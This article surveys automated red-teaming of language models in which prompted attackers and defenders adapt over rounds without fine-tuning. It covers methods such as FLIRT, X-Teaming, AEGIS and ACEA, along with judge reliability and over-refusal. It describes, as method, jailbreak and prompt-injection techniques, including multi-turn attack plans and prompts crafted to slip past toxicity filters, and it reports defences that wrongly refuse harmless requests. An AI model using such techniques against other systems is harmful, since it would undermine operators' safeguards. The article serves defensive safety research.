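# Red-teaming language models by prompting alone: attackers and defenders that adapt in context without fine-tuning

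## What red-teaming by prompting alone means

Red-teaming a language model means looking for inputs that make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failures before users or criminals find them. The failures range from insults and leaked personal data to working instructions for a crime. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts the practice as red-teaming whether people or another language model write the inputs. Red-teaming by prompting alone is a form of automated red-teaming in which one model attacks and another system defends. Both improve over repeated rounds because the text they read (their instructions, examples and stored notes) changes. The models' weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change.

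Researchers automated red-teaming because doing it by hand took so much labor. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that Anthropic used more than 100 crowdworkers to collect 42,000 red-teaming prompts for an early version of Claude, and that red-teaming Meta's Llama 2-Chat took over 350 people several months. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write the questions instead. This attacker produced half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them. A classifier marked 18,444 of the answers as offensive, or 3.7%. Later work kept the attacker, the target model, and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and added a defender, meaning whatever protects the target.

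Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to override the model's real instructions. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt injections that students plant in their essays to make an automatic grader award full marks.

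*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by what the adversary alters. A system receives a query *x* from its user and works in an environment *e*, which holds the documents and tool outputs it reads. An adversary who has watched earlier exchanges may alter *x*, which is a jailbreak, or *e*, which is an injection. The system should refuse a harmful query, but if a document is poisoned, it should finish the user's task and ignore the planted one. A defender that can only refuse therefore handles injections badly.

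### The contest over weights

The standard way to harden a neural network is adversarial training: attack the network, then train it on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down for image classifiers as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

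Here *θ* is the full set of weights, and *x* is an image with correct label *y*, both drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The perturbation *δ* is a small change to the image, 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. 𝔼 is the average over the data.

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that most increases this network's loss, and the outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the two alternate. The attack increases the loss in small steps, bringing the change back into 𝒮 whenever a step takes it outside, and then an ordinary training step adjusts *θ* on the altered images.

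The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no permitted change can fool the network. The guarantee holds only if the attack finds that maximum, and for images there was some reason to think it did. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers.

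With language models, both sides can be trainable. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, let one model play attacker and defender in turn and update its weights by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, with harmful replies below zero. The defender is rewarded for raising the score and the attacker for lowering it. The paper proves that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, then every prompt gets a safe reply. A defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so the value of the game cannot be negative. If some prompt drew a harmful reply, the attacker would send that prompt every time and make the value negative.

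### The same contest over text

Now freeze the weights. Each side still has a move, because each side can rewrite what its model reads. The problem becomes

$$\min_{d\in\mathbb{D}}\ \max_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q}\big[J(q,z)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad U(d)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,U_0$$

with the attacker's input *x* and the target's reply *z* produced by

$$x\sim R(\cdot\mid a,q),\qquad z\sim T(\cdot\mid d,x).$$

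- *R* is the attacking model and *T* the target together with any filter around it. Both have fixed weights.
- *a* is the text that steers the attacker and *d* the text that steers the defence. 𝔸 and 𝔻 are the sets of all texts short enough to fit.
- *q* is a harmful goal drawn from a list *Q*.
- *J* is the judge's verdict, 1 if the reply serves the goal and 0 if not. The average of *J* is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work.
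- *U(d)* is the share of harmless tasks that the defended system completes, *U₀* the share without a defence, and *ε* the loss the operator will put up with.

The condition on the right follows Le and colleagues, who include it because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

The most visible difference from fine-tuning is that each side searches over text instead of model weights. Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, so the usual gradient update, which slightly adjusts every weight, does not apply. Instead, a model reads a record of recent failures and proposes a new prompt, which the system keeps if it scores better. Some authors call the model's written criticism a "textual gradient", although the method does not compute derivatives.

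Each side also needs less access than it would for training, which requires the model's weights and the hardware to update them. An attacker that rewrites its prompts needs only permission to send them and read the replies. A defender also needs control over a filter or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message). Liu, Hsu and colleagues give their attacker and defender only this access and have them take turns.

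Keeping the weights fixed does not by itself secure that advantage. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, had already moved the min-max problem to the prompt, partly because generating enough attacks for ordinary adversarial training takes so much computation. Their defence is a short string added to the input, so the target's weights never change. But the algorithm chooses each token of that string by computing gradients through a model, so it needs a model with open weights. They then used the finished string on GPT-4, whose weights they could not see. The methods covered here use no gradients.

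Some of the theory developed for trained models applies less securely to prompted ones. The equilibrium proof of Liu, Jiang and colleagues assumes a defender that can always refuse. Training can in principle produce such a model, but an instruction to refuse everything may not, since jailbreaks exist because models do not follow their instructions on every input. Adding a filter that can block any message restores the assumption, but a defence made only of instructions has no such guarantee. The inner maximum is also less reliable, because text has no counterpart to the 100,000 restarts. In practice, "the worst attack" means the worst one that a particular prompted attacker wrote, so a measured attack success rate is best read as a lower bound on what a better attacker would achieve.

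### Where the adaptation sits

In-context adaptation means changing a model's behaviour through the text it reads while keeping its weights fixed. The text can be worked examples, written instructions or retrieved memory.

The oldest way to adapt a model through its prompt is to include worked examples. Perez and colleagues put five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt, favouring those that had drawn the most offensive replies, and had it generate similar ones. A defender's prompt can likewise include examples of jailbreaks followed by refusals. Nobody has to explain why an example worked, but the model may copy superficial features of the examples and miss what made them work, and every example takes up space in the prompt.

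Written instructions state explicitly what was learned from earlier failures. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), one component of the defence reads a batch of failures and returns a complete new list of additions to the system prompt, while a separate component writes rules that block particular tool calls. An instruction can cover attacks that no example resembles, but it also applies to every request, so a badly written one can worsen responses to harmless requests too.

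A system with retrieved memory stores lessons outside the prompt and fetches a few when they seem relevant. The system of Le and colleagues turns each successful attack into a stored policy that describes the conditions to look for and the response to give. For each new query, it selects up to three policies whose wording is close to the query's, along with the more general rules above them. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise activates only the rules that match the suspected type of attack, to limit interference with harmless queries. The store can grow without lengthening the prompt, but a rule can't help if the system fails to fetch it, and fetching one by mistake can block a harmless question. *Membrane* (2026) addresses mistaken blocking by storing a harmless counterpart beside each attack pattern.

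These categories overlap in practice. A retrieved policy is a written instruction once the model reads it, and it may well contain an example.

### One round in numbers

A round is one cycle in which attacks are tried and scored and one or both sides are then revised. (Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, use the word for a single exchange.) If *N* is the number of attacks, the attack success rate is

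$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{attack } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose an attacker sends ten attacks and six succeed, an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. The defender notices that most of the six present the request as fiction, so it adds a rule to the system prompt to judge each request by what the answer would enable, regardless of the story around it. On a second run of the same ten attacks, two succeed, and the ASR falls to 20%. The attacker then compares the eight failures with the two successes and rewrites the eight. Two of the rewrites succeed, so four of the ten attacks now work and the ASR rises to 40%.

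The fall in attack success rate from 60% to 20% overstates how well the rule works against an attacker who adapts, because those attacks were written before the rule existed. Against an attacker allowed one revision, the rule lowered the rate from 60% to 40%, and a second revision might raise it again. The defender also needs to test the rule on harmless requests. If the rule makes the model refuse one in ten requests from honest novelists, the over-refusal rate on those requests is 10%, and the condition on *U(d)* may already fail.

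The gap can be far wider in real systems. Le and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, protected DeepSeek-V4-Flash against HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The filter cut the success rate of plain requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that revises its prompts in response to the defended system, the filter cut the success rate from 98.0% to 97.9%.

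### From fine-tuned rounds to prompted ones

The first multi-round contests between language models updated the weights of both the attacker and the target. In MART, Ge and colleagues built both from the same 65-billion-parameter model. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on its earlier successes, the target answered, and reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. They then trained the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe answers and the target on its answers that were both safe and helpful.

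After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on a held-out set had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%, according to the same safety reward model that had chosen the training data. Human annotators found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The attack success rate against the current target rose from 29.7% to 31.9% in the second round, then fell to 10.2% in the fourth, when too few useful attacks were left to train on.

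Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, modelled red-teaming as a zero-sum game, which they called the Red Teaming Game. They kept a population of attackers and another of defenders, all with three billion parameters, to stop an attacker from settling on a single trick. They trained each new model by reinforcement learning against a mixture of the existing opponents, using eight data-centre GPUs. The attack success rate on the opening prompts of a dialogue fell from 52% to 1% as the defenders improved, while the final attackers raised the success rate against an untrained defender from 40% to 70%. Both sides improved by these measures, but the scores came from the same model that supplied the training rewards.

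Prompting looked weaker than fine-tuning at this stage. Ge and colleagues included an attacker that only read examples and never trained, and it was the weakest of those they compared. A year earlier, Perez and colleagues had found that adding examples to the prompt drew about as many offensive replies from their chatbot as fine-tuning the attacker on its successes, and with more variety. The two results are compatible because the 2022 chatbot stayed the same, whereas MART's target was retrained every round. An attacker that only imitates old successes becomes less effective as the target learns to resist them, and it has no way to work out why an attack failed.

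Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) describe their system in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* as the first adversarial game for language models in which both sides improve in context. They criticize MART for ignoring feedback from the defending model. This is a little harsh, since MART's attacker trains only on prompts that beat the current target, but nothing in MART examines the failures.

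Their case for leaving the weights alone begins with access, because nobody outside the developer can retrain a closed model at will. This seems to me the hardest of their reasons to answer, and it has lasted. Shen and colleagues make the same point about contests between rival teams, where a method that must update weights excludes any participant who won't share them. Fine-tuning a large model is also expensive, and the work has to be repeated whenever the base model changes or, as Le and colleagues add, a new family of attacks appears. This argument is sound but incomplete, because it counts only the cost of building a defence, while a longer prompt or an extra lookup adds to the cost of every later request.

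The last reason is that a system prompt can be reused with any model that accepts one, while adversarial training hardens only one set of weights and has to be repeated for the next model. Experiments are still needed to test whether the new model follows the prompt as well as the old one did.

Researchers have continued to develop methods that train model weights alongside prompted ones. *DataSentinel* (2025) trains a detector of prompt injections by alternating between the inner and outer problems, much as Mądry and colleagues did for images. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains attacker and defender together by reinforcement learning, and reports that the attacks tend to become less varied. *CoDeL* (2026) lists other such systems, including MAGIC, which optimises the attacker and defender in alternation, and GPT-Red, whose attacker learns by playing against a pool of defenders.

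## Setting up the attacker, defender, target and judge

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it. Before the first round, the experimenters decide what the attacker may do, what counts as a success, which model fills each role, and which attacks and harmless requests to hold back for the final test. Any of these decisions can change the reported rate by tens of percentage points. ACEA, a platform Shen and colleagues built to run any attacker against any defender, makes most of these choices explicit.

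### Who attacks, and what counts as success

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions the attacker works under, such as its access to the target. An attack success rate estimates the probability of success under that threat model, so two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing.

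Often they don't, because one attacker had more attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method got 392 replies per goal and scored 89%, while the other got one reply and scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An attacker that rewrites its prompt over 50 attempts therefore has to beat 50 plain repetitions to show that the rewriting helps.

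The attacker's position matters as much. Le and colleagues tested two defences, DRIFT and GuardAgent, on a coding agent. The defences cut the attack success rate from 90% to 21% and 28% when an outsider planted instructions in the agent's material, but the rate stayed above 90% with both when a malicious user gave the instructions directly.

A jailbreak usually counts as successful if the reply complies with a harmful request, though a compliant reply isn't necessarily dangerous. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked a reply as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. The attack goals also need checking. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from an earlier benchmark, they found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases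 and two prompts that broke no rule.

In ACEA, the attacker defines success by declaring an objective in advance, such as extracting a record or making the target exceed its authority. A round is a success if the attacker achieves that objective, a partial success if the target gives away other confidential material instead, and a failure if the attacker gets nothing. An earlier version had no partial grade, and the score of one thirty-round contest added up to 27.

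### One round in ACEA

The target is a chatbot with a store of documents. Shen and colleagues planted synthetic secrets in the store: account numbers, codes for overriding company policy, and a hidden system secret. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The platform asks the attacker for a message. It supplies the earlier conversation and any hints from previous rounds, and it can add a description of the target.
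2. The defender reads the message and answers "block" or "allow". It may instead supply a cleaned-up version for the target to read.
3. The target replies once, even if the defender blocked the message.
4. If the defender allowed the message, its output filter may edit the reply before the platform delivers it. After a block, the platform delivers nothing but keeps the reply for scoring.
5. The judge grades the round from the attack, the defender's decision, and the reply before and after filtering.

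Language models asked for confidential data often invent some, and a judge can't tell an invented account number from a real one by reading the reply. Planted secrets solve this problem because the operator knows every secret in the store. A program can check whether the reply contains one, and a match decides the round without a judge. This works only for objectives with a known answer, and a plain text match would miss a secret leaked in encoded form.

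Scoring blocked attacks separates the strength of the attack from the strength of the defence. If the platform discarded blocked messages, a weak attack would look the same as one that would have caused serious harm. ACEA scores the attacker on the harm in the raw reply and the defender on how much of that harm it removed. The attacker can therefore learn from its score even when the defender blocks everything, whereas a real attacker would see only a refusal. However, if the defender rewrites the message, the target answers only the rewritten version, so the effect of the original remains unknown.

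ACEA also records which of four things ended the round:

- the defender blocked the message;
- the defender altered the reply on its way out;
- the target refused unaided;
- the attack succeeded.

### Three rates from the same rounds

In ACEA's attack success rate (ASR), a round counts only if the attacker achieved its declared objective. Over *N* rounds, the platform also computes

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{nothing obtained in round } t]$$

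$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{defender blocked or filtered in round } t]$$

DR is the defence rate, and ADR is the attributed defence rate. Partial rounds count towards neither ASR nor DR, so the two may not add up to 1.

Suppose that in ten rounds the defender blocks four messages and edits one reply, the target refuses three times by itself, and two attacks succeed. The ASR is 20%. The defence rate is 80%, which includes the target's own refusals, and the attributed defence rate, which excludes them, is 50%.

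Defence rate and attributed defence rate can differ completely. Shen and colleagues built a deliberately minimal defence that asks a model one yes-or-no question about each message. Over thirty rounds, its defence rate was 1.000 and its attributed defence rate was 0.000, because the target refused all thirty attacks and the defence blocked none. A second run against a different target gave the same result.

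Even the attributed rate can overstate a defence's effect, because it counts blocks of attacks that the target would have refused anyway. The undelivered replies make it possible to check this. If the target would have refused three of the four blocked messages in the example, and the edited reply did contain what the attacker wanted, the defender prevented two successes and lowered the ASR from 40% to 20%. That is a smaller effect than either defence rate suggests.

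### Choosing the target

The main experiment tested one attacker against two defences, the minimal defence and a stronger three-stage classifier, on four targets. The attacker combines a technique, a cover story and a form of pressure, and has a language model write the message. The classifier checks messages against word patterns, has a model rate their intent, and scans replies for confidential data. Each defence ran on a large model and on one roughly forty times smaller. The table gives the attack success rates over thirty rounds.

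| Defence | Model behind it | Target 1 (GPT-4o) | Target 2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Target 3 (Gemma 3 27B) | Target 4 (Ministral 3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage classifier | large | 0.000 | 0.033 | not run | 0.000 |
| Three-stage classifier | small | 0.000 | 0.000 | not run | 0.000 |
| Minimal | large | 0.044 | 0.000 | not run | 0.633 |
| Minimal | small | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.700 |

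ACEA did not record which model served each target, so Shen and colleagues worked it out afterwards from request logs. The evidence for Targets 2 and 3 is weaker than for the other two.

The weakest pairing, the minimal defence on the small model, had an ASR of 0.000 on Target 2 and 0.700 on Target 4. Every defence looks nearly perfect on Target 2 because the target itself refuses almost everything. The defences differ clearly only on Target 4, where the attacker won 40 of 60 rounds against the minimal defence and none of 60 against the classifier. The model running the minimal defence made little difference there, with the attacker winning 21 of 30 rounds against the small model and 19 of 30 against the large one. If the reconstructed names are right, Ministral 3B was both filter and target in the 0.700 result, although the paper describes the two roles as using different models. This overlap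 explains little of the high ASR, since the large model did almost as badly.

A comparison of defences needs a target that sometimes fails. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the weakly aligned Vicuna-7B for this reason, and Le and colleagues left two of their three models out of one comparison because attacks on them rarely succeeded even without a defence. But results from a weak target may not carry over to a strong one. One defence that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested queries the model on several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. It lowered attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 65%, but had no such effect on the better-aligned Llama 2 when both models received identical inputs. An operator therefore needs a weak target to compare defences and the deployed model to estimate the remaining risk.

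Telling a strong target to be lax is not an obvious substitute for using a weak one. When Shen and colleagues switched Target 1 to its most permissive instructions, the weakest pairing scored 0.100 in a single run, compared with an average of 0.133 over three runs before the switch. With so few runs, the difference could easily be noise.

### Repeating the run

Those three earlier runs scored 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. If rounds were independent and each had a 20% chance of success, thirty straight failures would occur about once in 800 runs. But the rounds within a run are probably not independent, because the attacker builds on what worked earlier and the conversation carries over. If so, extra rounds in the same run would add less information than the same number of independent rounds, and repeating whole runs from a fresh start would be better.

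Shen and colleagues repeated runs only for Target 1, where the attacker also started in a different state than for the other targets. Differences between the Target 1 results and the others therefore mix two causes. Liu, Hsu and colleagues ran every AEGIS experiment three times and averaged the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran each attack three times. Even without a defence, the goals the attack could achieve were only moderately correlated between two runs (0.62).

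### Choosing the judge

Outside the cases that planted secrets can settle, the ASR depends on the judge's errors. If *α* is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second, the measured failure rate is 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

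Real judges differ by more than that. *TrailBlazer* (2026) rescored its trained attacker with three judges. On one target, the ASR was 85% with GPT-4o as the judge, 67% with GPT-oss and 22% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o tended to count indirect or metaphorical replies as successes, while the other two often did not. The attacker beat its rival under all three judges, so the ranking of methods stayed the same.

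Checking a judge against human labels takes modest work. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three candidate judges on 300 conversations labelled by two doctoral students, using F1, a score that combines missed successes and false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. The paper estimated that GPT-OSS-20B had an FPR of 0.12 and a miss rate of 0.15, and put the resulting error in the ASR at about 2.5 points. The error is that small, by the formula, only when the true rate lies between roughly 35% and 54%. If a defence cut the true rate to 2%, the ASR measured with the same judge would be about 13%, nearly all of it false alarms.

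Judges can also react to a reply's phrasing instead of its content. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a classifier trained for the task with three chat models prompted to act as judges, using 596 replies labelled by people. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, while the chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct "harmful" verdicts, but under 1% of the classifier's. Gao tested only small models with untuned instructions, so stronger judges may do much better. The weakness still matters for prompted defences, because a system prompt that makes the target apologise before complying could lower the measured ASR without preventing any harm.

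Schwinn and colleagues are more pessimistic. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four specialised judges often did little better than chance. On some goals the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so agreement between judges can't be treated as proof. However, the human labels covered only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. These were hard cases, and accuracy over all replies, including plain refusals, would be higher.

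Judges are also inconsistent and sometimes refuse to grade a reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent one judge identical prompts twice, with randomness turned off, and got a different verdict 4.7% of the time, so they took the majority of five votes. The judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second judge counted 167 of those 240 as successful attacks. Recording the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the ASR by seven to nine points for most defences.

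Le and colleagues used the same base model for the defended agent and the judge inside their loop. Zhou, Han and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the judge during the rounds and GPT-4o for the final scores, which guards against prompts that only exploit the first judge. Shen and colleagues did not record which model judged their rounds, so nobody can check its error rates.

### What each side may see

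Participants in ACEA need only exchange messages, without revealing their weights, prompts or code. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the attacker knowledge of the defence and let it test each candidate message against the lightweight filters before choosing one. In Le and colleagues' adaptive tests, the attacker could only query the defended system, and only a fixed number of times per goal. A better-informed attacker gives a success rate closer to the worst case, while a query-only attacker better represents an ordinary outsider.

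ACEA can also tell each side how to improve. After a round, the judge may attach a hint for the attacker and another for the defender. If a side lost and got no hint, a separate program writes one in three layers:

- **Recent rounds.** A language model reads a summary of the latest attacks, decisions and scores, and proposes one new strategy.
- **Past sessions.** The program looks up which strategies have worked or failed for that side before and adds them to the hint.
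- **The analysis prompt itself.** The program keeps several versions of the prompt that requests the analysis, and more often picks those that have led to larger gains. Once a version has enough sessions behind it, a model rewrites it in light of its failures.

The third layer measures a gain as the change in success rate between the early and late rounds of a session. This measure is noisy, given how much identical runs varied, and it also depends on what the opponent learned during those rounds.

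The hints are advisory, and ACEA scores participants the same way whether or not they follow them. Every run in the main comparison used the loop, so the table cannot show whether the hints helped either side. Running the pairings on Target 4 several times each with and without hints would test this directly.

### Attacks for learning and attacks for testing

A defender that has seen the test attacks may have memorised them. Zhou, Han and colleagues divided 155 jailbreak prompts into 80 for training and 75 for testing, and paired each test prompt with five harmful questions absent from training, for 375 test cases. To track progress between rounds, they combined the training jailbreaks with three other questions. That validation set tests the defence on new questions but not on new jailbreaks.

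Liu, Hsu and colleagues used training and test sets that differ more from each other. AEGIS learned from 40 essays written by a GPT model, with ten more for validation. The test set was 143 real student essays whose injections had worked undetected, plus 100 clean essays from the same course. A defence that does well on this test set has generalised from machine-written attacks to human ones. The students wrote their attacks before the defence existed, so testing on them cannot replace testing on new attacks written against it.

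Le and colleagues' defender starts each benchmark with an empty memory and meets the attacks one at a time, with no fixed split. Each attack is scored before the defender can learn from it. This resembles real use, but the final figure averages results from before and after the defender has gained experience, so it depends on the number and order of the attacks. ACEA's thirty-round averages have the same property.

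### Harmless requests

The harmless requests need the same care. XSTest, a common choice, contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Zhou, Han and colleagues used 50 of them to correct the defender during training and the other 200 to test it.

Ordinary requests are too easy a test for over-refusal. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted partial and full refusals under eleven defences and found consistently higher over-refusal rates on XSTest than on 1,000 everyday questions. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was the best overall at stopping unsafe requests, but with one model it fully refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts.

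The undefended target needs the same test, because it refuses some requests even without a defense. On one set of harmless tasks, Le and colleagues measured an over-refusal rate of 0% without their stored policies and 5.1% with them, so the policies account for all of the over-refusals. The assembled system also needs testing. Based on the separate error rates of seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected the full stack to wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but they measured 83%.

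Shen and colleagues report no such test, and every round in their comparison is an attack, so a filter that blocked every message would score 1.000 on both defence rate and attributed defence rate. One outside defence did score 1.000 on both by blocking all six attacks it faced, but the results don't show whether it would have let an honest question through.

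## Improving the attacker between rounds

An attacker with fixed weights has the same abilities on every attempt, so it improves only if its next prompt carries over something useful from earlier attempts. The simplest systems carry over prompts that worked. More elaborate ones add an explanation of each failure, a library of strategies, or a population of competing prompts. Reported success rates are higher for the more elaborate systems, but these also make more attempts, and few experiments separate the effect of the extra attempts from the effect of what is carried over.

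### Replacing the examples

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) built an attacker around a short list of examples that changes as attacks succeed. The attacker was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Most targets were image generators: Stable Diffusion and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety measures. The attacker's prompt held an instruction and four examples, all initially written by people. Each iteration has three steps.

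1. The attacker reads the examples and writes a new prompt of the same kind.
2. The target makes an image from that prompt, and two classifiers estimate how likely the image is to be unsafe.
3. If either classifier marks the image as unsafe, an update rule decides whether the new prompt replaces one of the examples.

Under the "first in, first out" rule, each new success replaces the oldest example in the list. The list then reflects recent successes, but after a few of them, no human-written examples remain to keep the attacker to its original purpose. Under "last in, first out", each new success replaces the previous one, so all but one of the original examples remain. This keeps the attacker on topic, but the attacker can learn only from the one example that changes.

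A third rule scores the list as a whole. Let *Xₜ* be the current list of *m* examples. The new prompt could replace any one of them, which gives *m* possible new lists, and keeping the old list is also an option. The rule picks the best of these *m* + 1 lists:

$$X_{t+1}=\arg\max_{X\in\mathcal{X}_t}\big[\lambda_1 O_1(X)+\lambda_2 O_2(X)\big]$$

Here 𝒳ₜ is the set of candidate lists. *O₁* measures effectiveness by adding up the classifiers' unsafe probabilities for the examples in the list. *O₂* measures diversity by adding up how much each pair of examples differs in meaning. The weights *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the trade-off. Raising *λ₂* produced more varied prompts, but they succeeded less often.

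The last rule, a hybrid, lets the new prompt replace only the most recent success, and only if that raises the list's score. If the list goes too long without a change, the rule forces a replacement.

Mehrabi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 iterations from three sets of starting examples, scoring only for effectiveness. They compared the rules with the sampling method of Perez and colleagues, which draws examples from a fixed pool of earlier attempts. The table shows the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image and the share that were distinct.

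| Update rule | Success, standard model | Distinct prompts | Success, most protected model | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 54.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% | 94.2% | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% |
| Hybrid | 69.7% | 97.3% | 34.6% | 96.8% |
| Sampling from a fixed pool | 33.6% | 97.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |

Every rule beat the fixed pool, which cannot improve on the successes it already contains. Scoring had the highest success rate on four of the five image generators, partly because it repeated prompts. On the standard model, only 57.1% of its prompts were distinct, so it found at most 571 different working prompts per 1,000 attempts. The hybrid succeeded less often but repeated so few prompts that at least 670 different ones must have worked. The hybrid was therefore better for a developer who wants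 to find and fix many failures. With another attacker, BLOOM, scoring reached an 86.6% success rate on one target using about 39 different prompts.

First in, first out was the least stable. With the generators' built-in safety filter switched on, its success rate was 80.9% on one version of Stable Diffusion and 11.9% on another, while last in, first out stayed between 28.3% and 48.2%. Only 5.8% of the prompts were distinct in the run that reached 80.9%. Drift from the original purpose is harder to see in these figures because the classifiers check only whether an image is unsafe. An attacker that had shifted to a different kind of harm from the one the examples asked for would still score well.

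The scoring formula can also target a particular defence. Mehrabi and colleagues added a term that favours prompts a toxicity classifier rates as harmless. Against the standard model, this reduced the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7% and the success rate from 93.2% to 53.6%. At least 46.9% of the prompts therefore both succeeded and would have passed a filter that checks only for toxic wording.

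In a smaller experiment with text, GPT-Neo was both attacker and target. The hybrid drew toxic replies 52.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for sampling from a fixed pool. Because GPT-Neo has no such training, this is weak evidence about chatbots trained to refuse requests.

### Reflecting on refusals

FLIRT drops failed prompts, although the target's reply may show why they failed. A reflective attacker reads that reply. *MAD-MAX* (2025) reproduces the instructions it shares with TAP, an earlier method that explores a branching tree of prompts. Under these instructions, the attacker receives the target's reply, the goal and a score after each attempt, and uses its notes on possible improvements to write the next prompt. The attacker keeps a record of failed attempts, but the target sees only the new prompt.

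Reflection lets the attacker learn from near misses, which a list of successes leaves out. But the attacker has to guess the cause of a refusal from its wording, and the target's stated reason may not be the real one. Getting a refusal also uses a query. *AutoRed* (2025) reduces the number of these queries by having a separate verifier score candidate prompts and send the weak ones back for rewriting. This helps only as far as the verifier's scores predict how the target will respond.

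*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) spreads each attack over a conversation, usually of up to seven turns. A planner writes many plans for each harmful goal, each with a persona, a setting and a path from a neutral opening to the goal. An attacker then follows one plan at a time, and a verifier grades every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If the grade stays level or rises, the attacker moves on to the plan's next step. If the grade falls, an optimiser writes a criticism of the last message, called a textual gradient, and rewrites the message, up to four times. If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it based on the conversation so far.

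X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reached 96.2% with a larger budget of fifty plans, ten turns and five rewrites. Its plans were also far more varied than those of ActorAttack, the strongest earlier method with public code, scoring 0.702 to ActorAttack's 0.278 on a measure of difference in meaning.

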